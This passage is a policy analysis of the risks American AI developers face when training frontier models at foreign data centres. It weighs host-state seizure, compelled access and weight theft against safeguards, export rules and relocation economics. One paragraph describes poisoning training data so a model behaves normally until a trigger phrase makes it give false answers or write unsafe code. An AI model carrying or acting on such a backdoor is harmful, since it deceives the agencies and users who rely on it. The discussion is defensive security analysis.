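At a site abroad, confidential computing makes it less useful to pressure the operator or recruit a technician, because neither has a readable copy of the weights. It also reduces what a host gains from seizure. The developer can stop releasing keys, and the decrypted weights disappear from the chips' memory when the power goes off, so the host is left with hardware but without a usable model. For this to work, the keys and the people who can release them have to stay in the developer's home country.

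The main weakness is vulnerability to physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models, which list the attacks a product is meant to withstand, exclude such attacks. This is probably because a typical customer is a bank or hospital that rents machines from a cloud company and wants protection from that company's administrators and other tenants. It assumes that someone is guarding the building, and may not want to pay for chips that can withstand attacks in a laboratory. A host state, however, can enter the building, take machines away and let specialists work on them for weeks.

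Current chips have other gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor, so a flaw in that processor can expose the AI chip too. An attacker may also be able to combine operations that are harmless on their own into a sequence that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, tries to solve both problems by not trusting the ordinary processor and by verifying the order of operations.

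Developers cannot add such features to a chip after delivery. According to Thiergart and colleagues, developers have to negotiate them with chip makers years before they can use the chip, while its architecture is still open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes special hardware to guard weights in places where trusted execution environments are not secure enough. A foreign training site would be such a place, but the hardware is still a proposal.

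### Buildings designed to resist states

The most detailed plan for a secure site is the draft SL5 standard, published in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in 10 families, which add to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version mainly covers what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attack equivalent to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

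The standard calls for a network with no outside connections. Within it, separate areas called weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls the software. Shielded racks reduce stray radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, so that nobody outside can reconstruct data from them. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the secure rooms, and they escort everyone else.

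These measures address spies and exfiltration most directly. They also make a secret order less effective, because a coerced employee cannot copy the weights alone. But they depend on the site's guards and the local police being on the developer's side. The standard sets an alarm response time of 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Abroad, the guards who respond are subject to the host country's law. They can keep out a burglar, but they may be arrested if they turn away a police officer with a warrant.

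Vetting is also harder abroad. Applicants would fill in a private version of the US government's clearance form, and the developer would check their answers against sources that companies can lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is limited and may need government help, and they have not settled how to screen non-US citizens or staff in international offices. They also leave open whether a developer's certification of its own building means much without government accreditation.

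The standard would make it difficult to split one training run between a home site and a foreign one. Each enclave must be in a single building, and transfers too large for the capped connection must travel on encrypted drives. The proposal acknowledges that training across several sites may prove infeasible on these terms. A speculative alternative is to carry the updates between sites by hand once a day. If one site were abroad, every drive would pass through the host country's customs.

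Official guidance is less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still an initial draft in July. It analyzes security gaps and makes basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites need their own threat model because they concentrate so much value and attract both capable states and sophisticated insiders.

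A finished model is easier to protect than one in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 buildings that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would leave out every feature the site does not need and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

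RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a centre today, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible. Much of the difference is probably due to the centre's narrower task. Its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter. Training can't work under these restrictions because researchers change the code and technicians keep replacing failed chips. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the same restrictions limit their general use. A developer could put one abroad to run a valuable model for a host government, but could not train the next model there.

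### Location checks and remote disabling

A location check tests whether a chip is still in the country its seller was allowed to ship it to. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method that has received the most attention. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its built-in key. The delay between signal and reply gives the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

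Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a server arrives after a round trip of 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A server in Abu Dhabi that received such a reply could rule out that the chip had been moved to China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

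The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced American chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, would also have accepted regular inspections, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of the chips. The administration had not endorsed the bill by mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

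Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass the act, as it has done every year for half a century.

Chip makers resisted the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the location feature could give hackers a way in.

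Nvidia has since adopted part of the idea voluntarily. On 30 November it said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

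Location checks do little against the four host-state acts. If the UAE seized a cluster in Abu Dhabi and left it where it was, every chip would still report the right location. The checks would help only if the host moved the chips abroad or let a third state take them.

Remote disabling would affect seizure more directly. Under one possible design, each chip would need a fresh digital licence at regular intervals and would stop working without it. If a licence lasted 30 days, a host that seized the cluster could run it for at most a month. A state that wanted two years of computing power would lose about 96% of it. The host could still copy readable weights during that month.

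No law requires such a switch. The Chip Security Act contains a clause that it may not be read as requiring one, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill. Infobae reported that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence before connecting.

A host has good reason to refuse chips with a foreign off-switch. Washington could use the switch in a dispute over oil or arms sales, and a hacker who gained control of it could stop every cluster at once. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether even location software could serve as a back door for the United States, which Nvidia denies. A switch that needed both governments' consent might reassure the host, but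 the host could then block its use after a seizure.

The switch also poses a risk to the developer. It would let the home state stop the developer's training run abroad, and a faulty licence server could stop the run by accident.

### The terms between the United States and the UAE

Governments can agree on rules for a site before the chips arrive, and the home state can write conditions into its export licences. The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE is the most important example, but neither government has published the full security terms.

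According to press reports, G42 would receive 100,000 of the 500,000 chips that the UAE may import each year, and American companies running data centres on the campus would receive the rest. Just Security found it unclear in 2025 how the American companies would qualify for their share, and whether G42 would help manage chips it did not own. G42's role matters more to a developer than the split, because a local company that maintains the machines can reach the weights even if it owns none of the chips.

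The rules on who may use the site are a little clearer. The Gulf agreements impose strict security and reporting requirements on a select group of end users, according to Mondaq. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that takes a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from using large clusters remotely, Eastland reported. The rule restricts third countries' access to the computing power but does not address what Emirati officials may do inside the building.

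Almost nothing is public about what the operators must report. In 2025 Just Security listed several unknowns, including what security information the US government would receive, which physical and digital protections it would require, who could log in from outside, and what penalties it could impose. It was also unclear whether the site would have the legal protection of a data embassy. Two months after the agreement, CNAS wrote that officials were still developing the security measures. Officials may have settled these points since, but the public cannot check.

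General export law already gives Washington some power over the companies involved. Because it applies to the chips themselves, even a foreign data centre operator can be liable for what its tenants do with them. Mondaq puts the maximum civil fine at about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. Wilful offenders risk up to 20 years in prison, and the US government can also bar a company from buying American technology. IAPS proposes also using export licences to discourage data centres from buying Chinese components.

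These penalties work against a company such as G42, which has money to lose and needs more chips, but less well against the Emirati state, which the United States can punish mainly by withholding future deliveries. The known terms also serve the US government's interests more clearly than the developer's, because they are meant to keep chips and computing power away from China. A host could comply with all of them while secretly copying an American company's model.

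An agreement between governments could forbid such copying, but the home state could enforce it only after discovering the copying. Like investment treaties and insurance, such an agreement is therefore more useful against open acts, such as seizure, than against secret ones.

### Cover against each act

The ratings below are judgements of how well each safeguard would work against a determined host state. "Good" means the safeguard would defeat most attempts, and "partial" means it would make them harder or less rewarding.

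Seizure is the only act with no good safeguard. Remote disabling would reduce the host's gain but is not in force, and an agreement depends on the host keeping its word. Division of work is the only safeguard rated good against any of the four acts, and it works only while the frontier model stays at home. A developer that trains its best model abroad loses that safeguard and has at most partial protection against each act.

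| Safeguard | Seizure | Compelled access | Spies among staff | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier work kept at home | None | Good | Good | Good |
| Confidential computing | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SL5 building or RAND's inference centre | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Location checks | Little | None | None | None |
| Remote disabling | Partial | None | None | None |
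| Government agreement and licences | Partial | Little | Little | Little |

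## What the home state could lose, and how it restricts building abroad

Most of these safeguards cost the developer money or slow its researchers, while the home state would suffer much of the harm they prevent. A developer may therefore choose weaker security than its government wants, or accept a foreign site that its government would want it to refuse.

### Losses that the developer does not bear

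If a rival state obtains a frontier model, the developer loses sales and part of its technical lead. The home state can lose more, because the rival may use the model for purposes unrelated to the developer's business. For example, a model good at finding software flaws could help the rival's hackers break into hospitals, banks and power companies. Brookings warns that theft could speed up China's progress, and that a breach could quickly become a strategic disadvantage because so much value is concentrated in one building.

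The host or a spy could also tamper with the model. Someone who can change the training data could train a model to behave normally until a chosen phrase appears in a prompt, and then to give false answers or write unsafe code. If government agencies at home later relied on that model, the damage would spread far beyond the developer. There appears to be no public case of a state doing this to a frontier model.

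The home state also bears most of the loss from becoming dependent on a host. According to Brookings, a host with a large share of American AI infrastructure could use it as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the cost of moving would make that leverage hard to avoid. Each developer chooses only its own site, but the host's leverage depends on how much computing power all the developers put there. Suppose five American developers each put a fifth of their computing power in the same Gulf country. Each could survive losing that fifth, but the host could interrupt all five companies' computing there at once, and they would then compete for the same few replacement sites.

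Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, which grew out of many separate commercial decisions. It considers the comparison imperfect and doubts that AI infrastructure will become as concentrated. The United States also has leverage over the host as long as the host needs new American chips every few years.

The home state may also have to defend the site. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings expects that the United States could take on new security commitments if training clusters that are slow to rebuild are concentrated abroad. The UAE has its own air defences, so the main burden on Washington might be the promise to fight for the site rather than the supply of air-defence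 missiles. A developer bears neither burden, so it has no reason to consider them when it compares electricity prices.

### Why developers may spend too little on security

Suppose, as an invented example, that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the whole country, including the developer, $20 billion. The gap between these losses affects spending on security. The developer can buy four security measures, starting with the one that gives the best value.

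| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Expected saving for the developer | Expected saving for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | Falls from 10% to 6% | $80 million | $800 million |
| Second | $50 million | Falls from 6% to 4% | $40 million | $400 million |
| Third | $150 million | Falls from 4% to 3% | $20 million | $200 million |
| Fourth | $300 million | Falls from 3% to 2.5% | $10 million | $100 million |

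The developer would stop after the first measure because the second costs more than it saves the company, but the country would benefit from the first three. Stopping early saves the developer $200 million a year in security costs but leaves the country with $600 million more in expected losses.

Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that slows its researchers with strict controls may fall behind a rival without them, even if both would prefer that everyone be careful.

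The gap may be smaller than in the example. A developer that lost its best model could also lose government contracts, investors and its customers' trust. Some developers also spend on security because they fear what others could do with a stolen model. The government can narrow the gap too, by paying for security, requiring it or refusing permission for a site.

A foreign site can also benefit the home state in ways the developer does not count. If the site keeps the host country buying American chips instead of Chinese ones, the United States gains influence, but the developer earns nothing from it. A government could therefore want more sites abroad than its companies would build on their own. Much of the disagreement over American policy is about whether these benefits are larger than the home state's potential losses.

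### Refusal or partnership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the AI training clusters then being planned should be kept in the United States or close democratic allies, because he expected them to train systems more capable than people. He warned that a Gulf autocracy could steal the weights, or seize the cluster once the race with China became intense. He added that even an unused threat would give the autocracy leverage over the most important technology of the time, and compared this to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. He thought the United States had enough natural gas to power the clusters and blamed permits and climate commitments for the delay in building them there.

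Janet Egan, who wrote CNAS's 2025 report on global computing power, favours conditional partnerships with host states, as does the paper *AI Oases*. Both warn that host states may turn to China if the United States refuses them its technology. Washington would then lose the sales and its say over who uses the computing power.

This argument for partnership depends partly on how many AI chips China can supply. Huawei made few in 2025, but the argument gets stronger as its output grows. Even so, refusing a partnership would keep American weights out of the host's reach, whatever chips the host bought instead. Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned that the model could be stolen or seized, while supporters of partnership are mainly concerned that the host could turn to China.

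The two sides are closer on frontier training, which Egan would also keep in the United States and its closest allies. They differ more over large clusters that run finished models, because developers could later use many of the same chips for training.

In an August 2026 paper, Brookings takes neither side and asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Its answer would depend on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what the site runs and how well the host's aims match those of the United States. It puts inference for research in the same high-risk group as training, since both serve to develop new models. The paper only sets out the questions, and Brookings planned to propose policies over the following nine months. The project has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad.

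### The diffusion rule and the Gulf agreements

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted host countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Finland, would have faced few limits on advanced chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could have imported almost none. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and more than 100 other countries would each have been capped at about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although approved companies could have imported more.

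The rule would also have limited the share of their computing power that American companies could put abroad. A company with the broadest form of approval would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could have placed at most a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. A company would have needed more than 14 gigawatts worldwide to put 1 gigawatt in Abu Dhabi under the 7% limit, assuming it used the same chips everywhere.

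These percentages would have directly limited dependence, since no single host outside the circle of allies could have held a large share of an approved company's computing power. They would have done less to prevent theft, because even a small share is enough to hold a complete copy of a model. The rule's separate licence for exporting weights was meant to address theft.

None of these limits took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That same month Trump announced the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which marked a move from general limits to deals with individual governments. The UAE was reportedly allowed 500,000 chips a year, ten times what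 the rule would have allowed it over three years without special approval.

The replacement took eighteen months. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticizes the administration for discarding a working policy before it had a new one. In the meantime, Chinese companies could rent time on chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

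On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most American export controls, filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect three days later. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

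Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to foreign companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 0.04% of the computing power projected for the complete Stargate UAE cluster. The rule counts connected sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them.

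WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which the law firms wrote for their clients, describe who has to do what.

| Who | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of chips and servers | Check who owns or controls the data centre's customers, and get a licence if restricted companies will use more than the threshold |
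| Data centre operators abroad, including American ones | Get a licence before starting to provide that much computing power to restricted companies |
| Operators that already provide it | Get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions |
| Suppliers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Get a licence for advanced AI chips, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier sends monthly reports |
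| Suppliers to the UAE | Get a licence, unless only preapproved entities take part in the sale |

The duty can also apply to chips that an operator installed years ago. If the operator later starts renting them to a restricted company above the threshold, it needs authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to give enough information about them, the supplier must assume that they include a restricted company. The one notable exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

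An American developer that rents a whole building abroad and has no Chinese customers should therefore have little trouble with the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban American chips in allied countries. The developer would have to answer questions about its ownership and customers, and in the UAE the supplier might need a licence. But Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers a customer that supplies models to a restricted company. A developer could therefore bring its foreign site under the rule by selling its services to a Chinese-owned firm.

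A developer in a shared building has more reason to worry, because its landlord could lose access to new chips for serving a restricted tenant without a licence. The rule could make landlords find out more about the developer's fellow tenants, but it does not require them to tell the developer what they learn.

The rule also puts pressure on host governments. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by imposing import restrictions or adding companies or other organisations to its trade blacklist.

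The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything to its customer. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required licences for chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. A successful court challenge could remove some of the new duties.

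The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. American export law now restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign clusters more tightly, but it no longer has a control specifically on the theft or transfer of an American model. It also no longer limits how much computing power an American company may place in one country. The November rule therefore addresses one way a rival could gain from foreign sites, but does almost nothing to reduce the home state's dependence on the host.

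### The threat of a tax on foreign data centres

Four days after BIS filed the rule, Trump said that American companies that built data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". If data centres went to other countries, he said, "China will take all of them" (Daly and Cooper, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). He gave no details of how he would enforce the tax and said he had not yet told his officials. The White House's summary of the briefing did not describe a mechanism either, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

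The threatened tax had not become law by late November. On 24 November, Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* still described it as a political threat, and press reports up to 25 November mentioned no executive order or bill to impose it.

Trump would probably need Congress to pass the tax, because the constitution gives Congress the power to tax and he named no existing law that would let him impose this one. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains that a tariff is also a poor fit, because tariffs apply to imports and a data centre in Finland is not one. From January 2027 he would have to persuade a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

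Export controls could give him a faster route. BIS can add countries to the five for which the November rule requires a licence. That alone would not stop an American company from sending chips to its own site, because the rule has an exception for American recipients. If BIS also removed the exception, it could block a site by refusing licences, without a tax. There is no sign that it plans to do so.

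Trump's threat applies to allies as well as other hosts. His own example was Finland, which is a NATO member and would have been in the most trusted group under the diffusion rule. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports him as saying that his administration would not allow a planned data centre there to proceed. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* cites the BBC as saying that he meant Google, which announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland, including in energy projects.

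Trump also did not say whether the tax would apply to the Abu Dhabi campus he unveiled with the Emirati president in May 2025. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that he did not define which projects a restriction would cover and gave no specific evidence that a blanket ban would keep China from using advanced chips. His reason is hard to apply to an American company's own site in Finland, where the government is an ally and the company chooses its customers.

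Jobs and income seem to have mattered as much as security. In mid-September Trump criticised Google's plans, writing that the company was going to Finland because American permits seemed too difficult, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Later that month he complained that other countries would "make a fortune" from data centres, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax* (2026). Unlike a security policy, a policy meant to keep jobs at home has no need to distinguish between an ally and a Gulf autocracy.

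Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said in September that he was "not very worried" about Trump's comments (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). Finland's own regulators have so far done more to delay Google's project. Freedom Bunker reports that they ordered the project company to suspend work at two of the sites after it cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without an environmental assessment.

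Keeping data centres in the United States also requires places to build them. Voters supported limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by IBTimes UK. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which could make domestic construction easier, but the House still had to vote on it. If the US government restricts foreign sites while American communities block domestic ones, developers may end up with less computing power without making it safer.

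## Comparing host-state risk with the cost of regulation

Regulation can deter relocation or encourage it, so the claim that host-state risk deters relocation more than regulation does is ambiguous. Rules at home, such as a county ban on new data centres, can push a developer abroad by making domestic training slower or more expensive. The question is then whether fear of the host state discourages relocation more than these rules encourage it.

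The home state can also forbid or penalise leaving, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done and Trump's threatened tax would do. Regulation and host-state risk then both keep the developer at home, and while both are present it is hard to tell whether either would be enough alone. Governments also write such rules partly because they fear host states, so some of the deterrence that appears to come from regulation ultimately comes from host-state risk.

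As of early December 2026, no general American rule prevents a developer from training models in Canada, Finland or the UAE, although some chip sales need a licence. The comparison therefore depends mainly on rules that give developers a reason to move training abroad.

### The argument

The argument that host-state risk keeps developers at home despite such rules has five premises:

1. Moving the training run would free the developer from the rule.
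2. The expected loss abroad is greater than the cost the developer would avoid.
3. The developer bears that loss and recognises it.
4. The risk abroad is greater than the same risk at home.
5. No host is both lightly regulated and trustworthy.

If the developer would still be subject to the rule after moving, regulation gives it no reason to leave, so there is no move for host-state risk to deter. If any of the other premises is false, host-state risk may still exist, but it may not be the reason the developer stays.

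### Which rules a developer can escape by moving

Moving training abroad is most effective for avoiding power monitoring. An American agency that searches American electricity data for large training runs will not find one in Abu Dhabi. It might still find the site on satellite images, and the government could instead require American developers to report their runs wherever they take place. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report very large training runs, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Power monitoring costs developers little because utilities already meter their electricity, so a developer with no runs to hide would gain almost nothing by avoiding it.

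Local building restrictions cost more, and they are spreading. On 3 November 2026, American voters approved measures that included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Grove City in Ohio now requires approval for developments using more than 20 megawatts, a tenth of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first block. In September Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company when outside events stop it from performing, over a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI. Environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had made it hard to secure power, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

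A developer can usually escape a county's rules by moving to another county. Financial Express cites a late-October Reuters count of 41 ballot measures in 38 jurisdictions across only 10 states. Developers can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants beside a site. Brookings says American developers are doing this faster than those in most other major economies, although gas and turbines are in short supply. The benefit of going abroad is therefore only the foreign site's advantage over the best site still available at home.

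Statewide limits would leave developers fewer places to build. Financial Express cites an estimate that Texas could account for about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030. In November Texas elected Gina Hinojosa as governor, and Reuters counted her among the winning Democrats who had campaigned partly on restricting data centres.

Moving training abroad does not exempt a company from rules that depend on where its models are marketed. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Operations count towards that threshold whether they run in Abu Dhabi or Texas.

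Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If revenue continued at that rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $980 million, and moving the training site would not change it.

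Training a model in Europe does not bring it under the EU AI Act, because Article 2 exempts development work before a model goes on the market. A US developer could avoid the act by not selling in Europe, but it would not need to move its training abroad to do so.

Some state laws apply to the developer itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company based in San Francisco would not avoid these rules by training in Finland, because the law's definition of a developer does not depend on where the chips are. The penalties are also too small to justify moving a cluster.

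Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity to less monitored places. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and the growing use of free models on people's own computers. Smugglers and individual users can hide more easily than a company with a 200-megawatt site, so these examples are weak evidence of how frontier developers would respond. Gomes favours checks built into the chips, which a developer could not escape by moving its hardware.

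### The break-even probability

Suppose that moving saves a developer R dollars a year in regulatory costs, and that the developer loses L dollars if the host acts against it. If the chance of such an act is p per year, the expected loss is p × L. Moving pays as long as p × L is less than R, so the break-even probability is:

p* = R / L

Suppose that moving a training site abroad saves a developer $200 million a year in regulatory costs. If the host state could take only the hardware, worth $6 billion for a new 200-megawatt site, the move would save money on average as long as the chance of seizure was below 3.3% a year, or about once in 30 years. If the developer would also lose weights and a technical lead worth $50 billion, the total loss would be $56 billion, and the chance would have to be below 0.36% a year, or about once in 280 years.

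Judging by the cost of delay, $200 million is a reasonable figure for R. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so it earned about $1.82 in revenue for every dollar of that spending. A $6 billion site written down over five years costs $1.2 billion a year. At Anthropic's ratio, a one-year delay would lose about $2.2 billion in revenue and save $1.2 billion, for a net loss of about $1 billion, or $200 million a year over five years. The estimate is rough because it leaves out other costs, such as staff, and because a training site earns revenue only indirectly. A developer that fell a year behind its competitors could lose much more.

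The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers. The $2 billion in the first row is the hypothetical private loss from theft in the earlier comparison of the developer's loss with the country's.

| What the developer loses | L | p* if R is $200 million | p* if R is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights, at a low estimate | $2 billion | 10% | 50% |
| Hardware | $6 billion | 3.3% | 17% |
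| Hardware, weights and lead | $56 billion | 0.36% | 1.8% |

The $50 billion far exceeds the cost of replacing a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that put a frontier training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all of the $50 billion is therefore the value of being ahead. The full sum is about 3% of the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reportedly wanted for its stock market listing, so even a modest fall in investors' confidence could cost that much.

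But a host that copies a model for its own agencies takes no customers from the developer, and competitors would erode the developer's lead within a year or two anyway. The loss may then be closer to $2 billion, and the developer could accept a 10% chance of theft each year. The larger figure is more plausible if the host passes the weights to a competitor, or if the theft becomes public and customers leave.

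The formula also uses a single p, although seizure and copying have different probabilities. A 1% yearly chance of seizure has an expected cost of $60 million, which leaves $140 million of the $200 million saving. If a copy costs the developer $50 billion, a yearly chance of copying of only 0.28% cancels the rest. A developer that thinks seizure is unlikely could still stay at home because of a small risk of theft.

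Nobody can estimate probabilities this small from the historical record. One executive might put the chance of copying at 0.2% and another at 0.5%, and they would make opposite decisions with no evidence to show who was right. The formula also treats a 0.36% chance of losing $56 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss would want a host where the chance of copying was well below p*.

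### Who bears the loss, and whether developers see it

The calculation predicts what a developer will do only if L is the loss the developer itself would bear. As described above, the chip owner may bear much of the loss from a seizure, and the home state much of the loss from a theft. But long contracts can shift part of the hardware loss back to the developer. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity. A developer with such a contract abroad might have to keep paying for a cluster that the host state had seized, unless the contract excused payment.

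At least one developer recognises the risks of both theft and the loss of a large facility. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 warned that nation-states, insiders and people hired under false identities could steal its technology, and that its employees could come under pressure to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said its other facilities might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

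Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by CBS News. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how heavily a company weighs that risk.

Anthropic's plans are better evidence, and they count against the argument because the company presents foreign sites as a way to reduce risk. It said it was expanding its data centres abroad to depend less on the United States, where most of them are and where it fears moratoriums, new regulation and power failures. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reported this but did not say which countries Anthropic had in mind or whether it would train frontier models there.

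Dividing sites between countries reduces a developer's risk of losing all its computing power at once. Suppose each of two governments has an independent 2% chance per year of shutting down every site on its territory. A developer with all its sites in one country has a 2% chance per year of losing them all. If it divides them equally between the two countries, that chance falls to 0.04%, although the chance of losing at least half rises to about 4%.

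Dividing sites between two countries increases the risk of theft if both hold a full copy of the weights. If each government has a 2% chance of copying them, the chance of theft almost doubles, to about 4%. Spreading sites therefore makes sense for a developer worried mainly about moratoriums, but one worried mainly about theft has a good reason to keep its best model in one country.

### Coercion by the home government

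A developer also faces coercion at home, so only the additional risk abroad counts against a move. If theft would cost the developer $50 billion and a foreign site raises the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 5.2%, the expected cost rises by $100 million a year, and a yearly saving of $200 million still justifies moving. If the chance rises to 5.5%, the expected cost rises by $250 million a year and the developer should stay.

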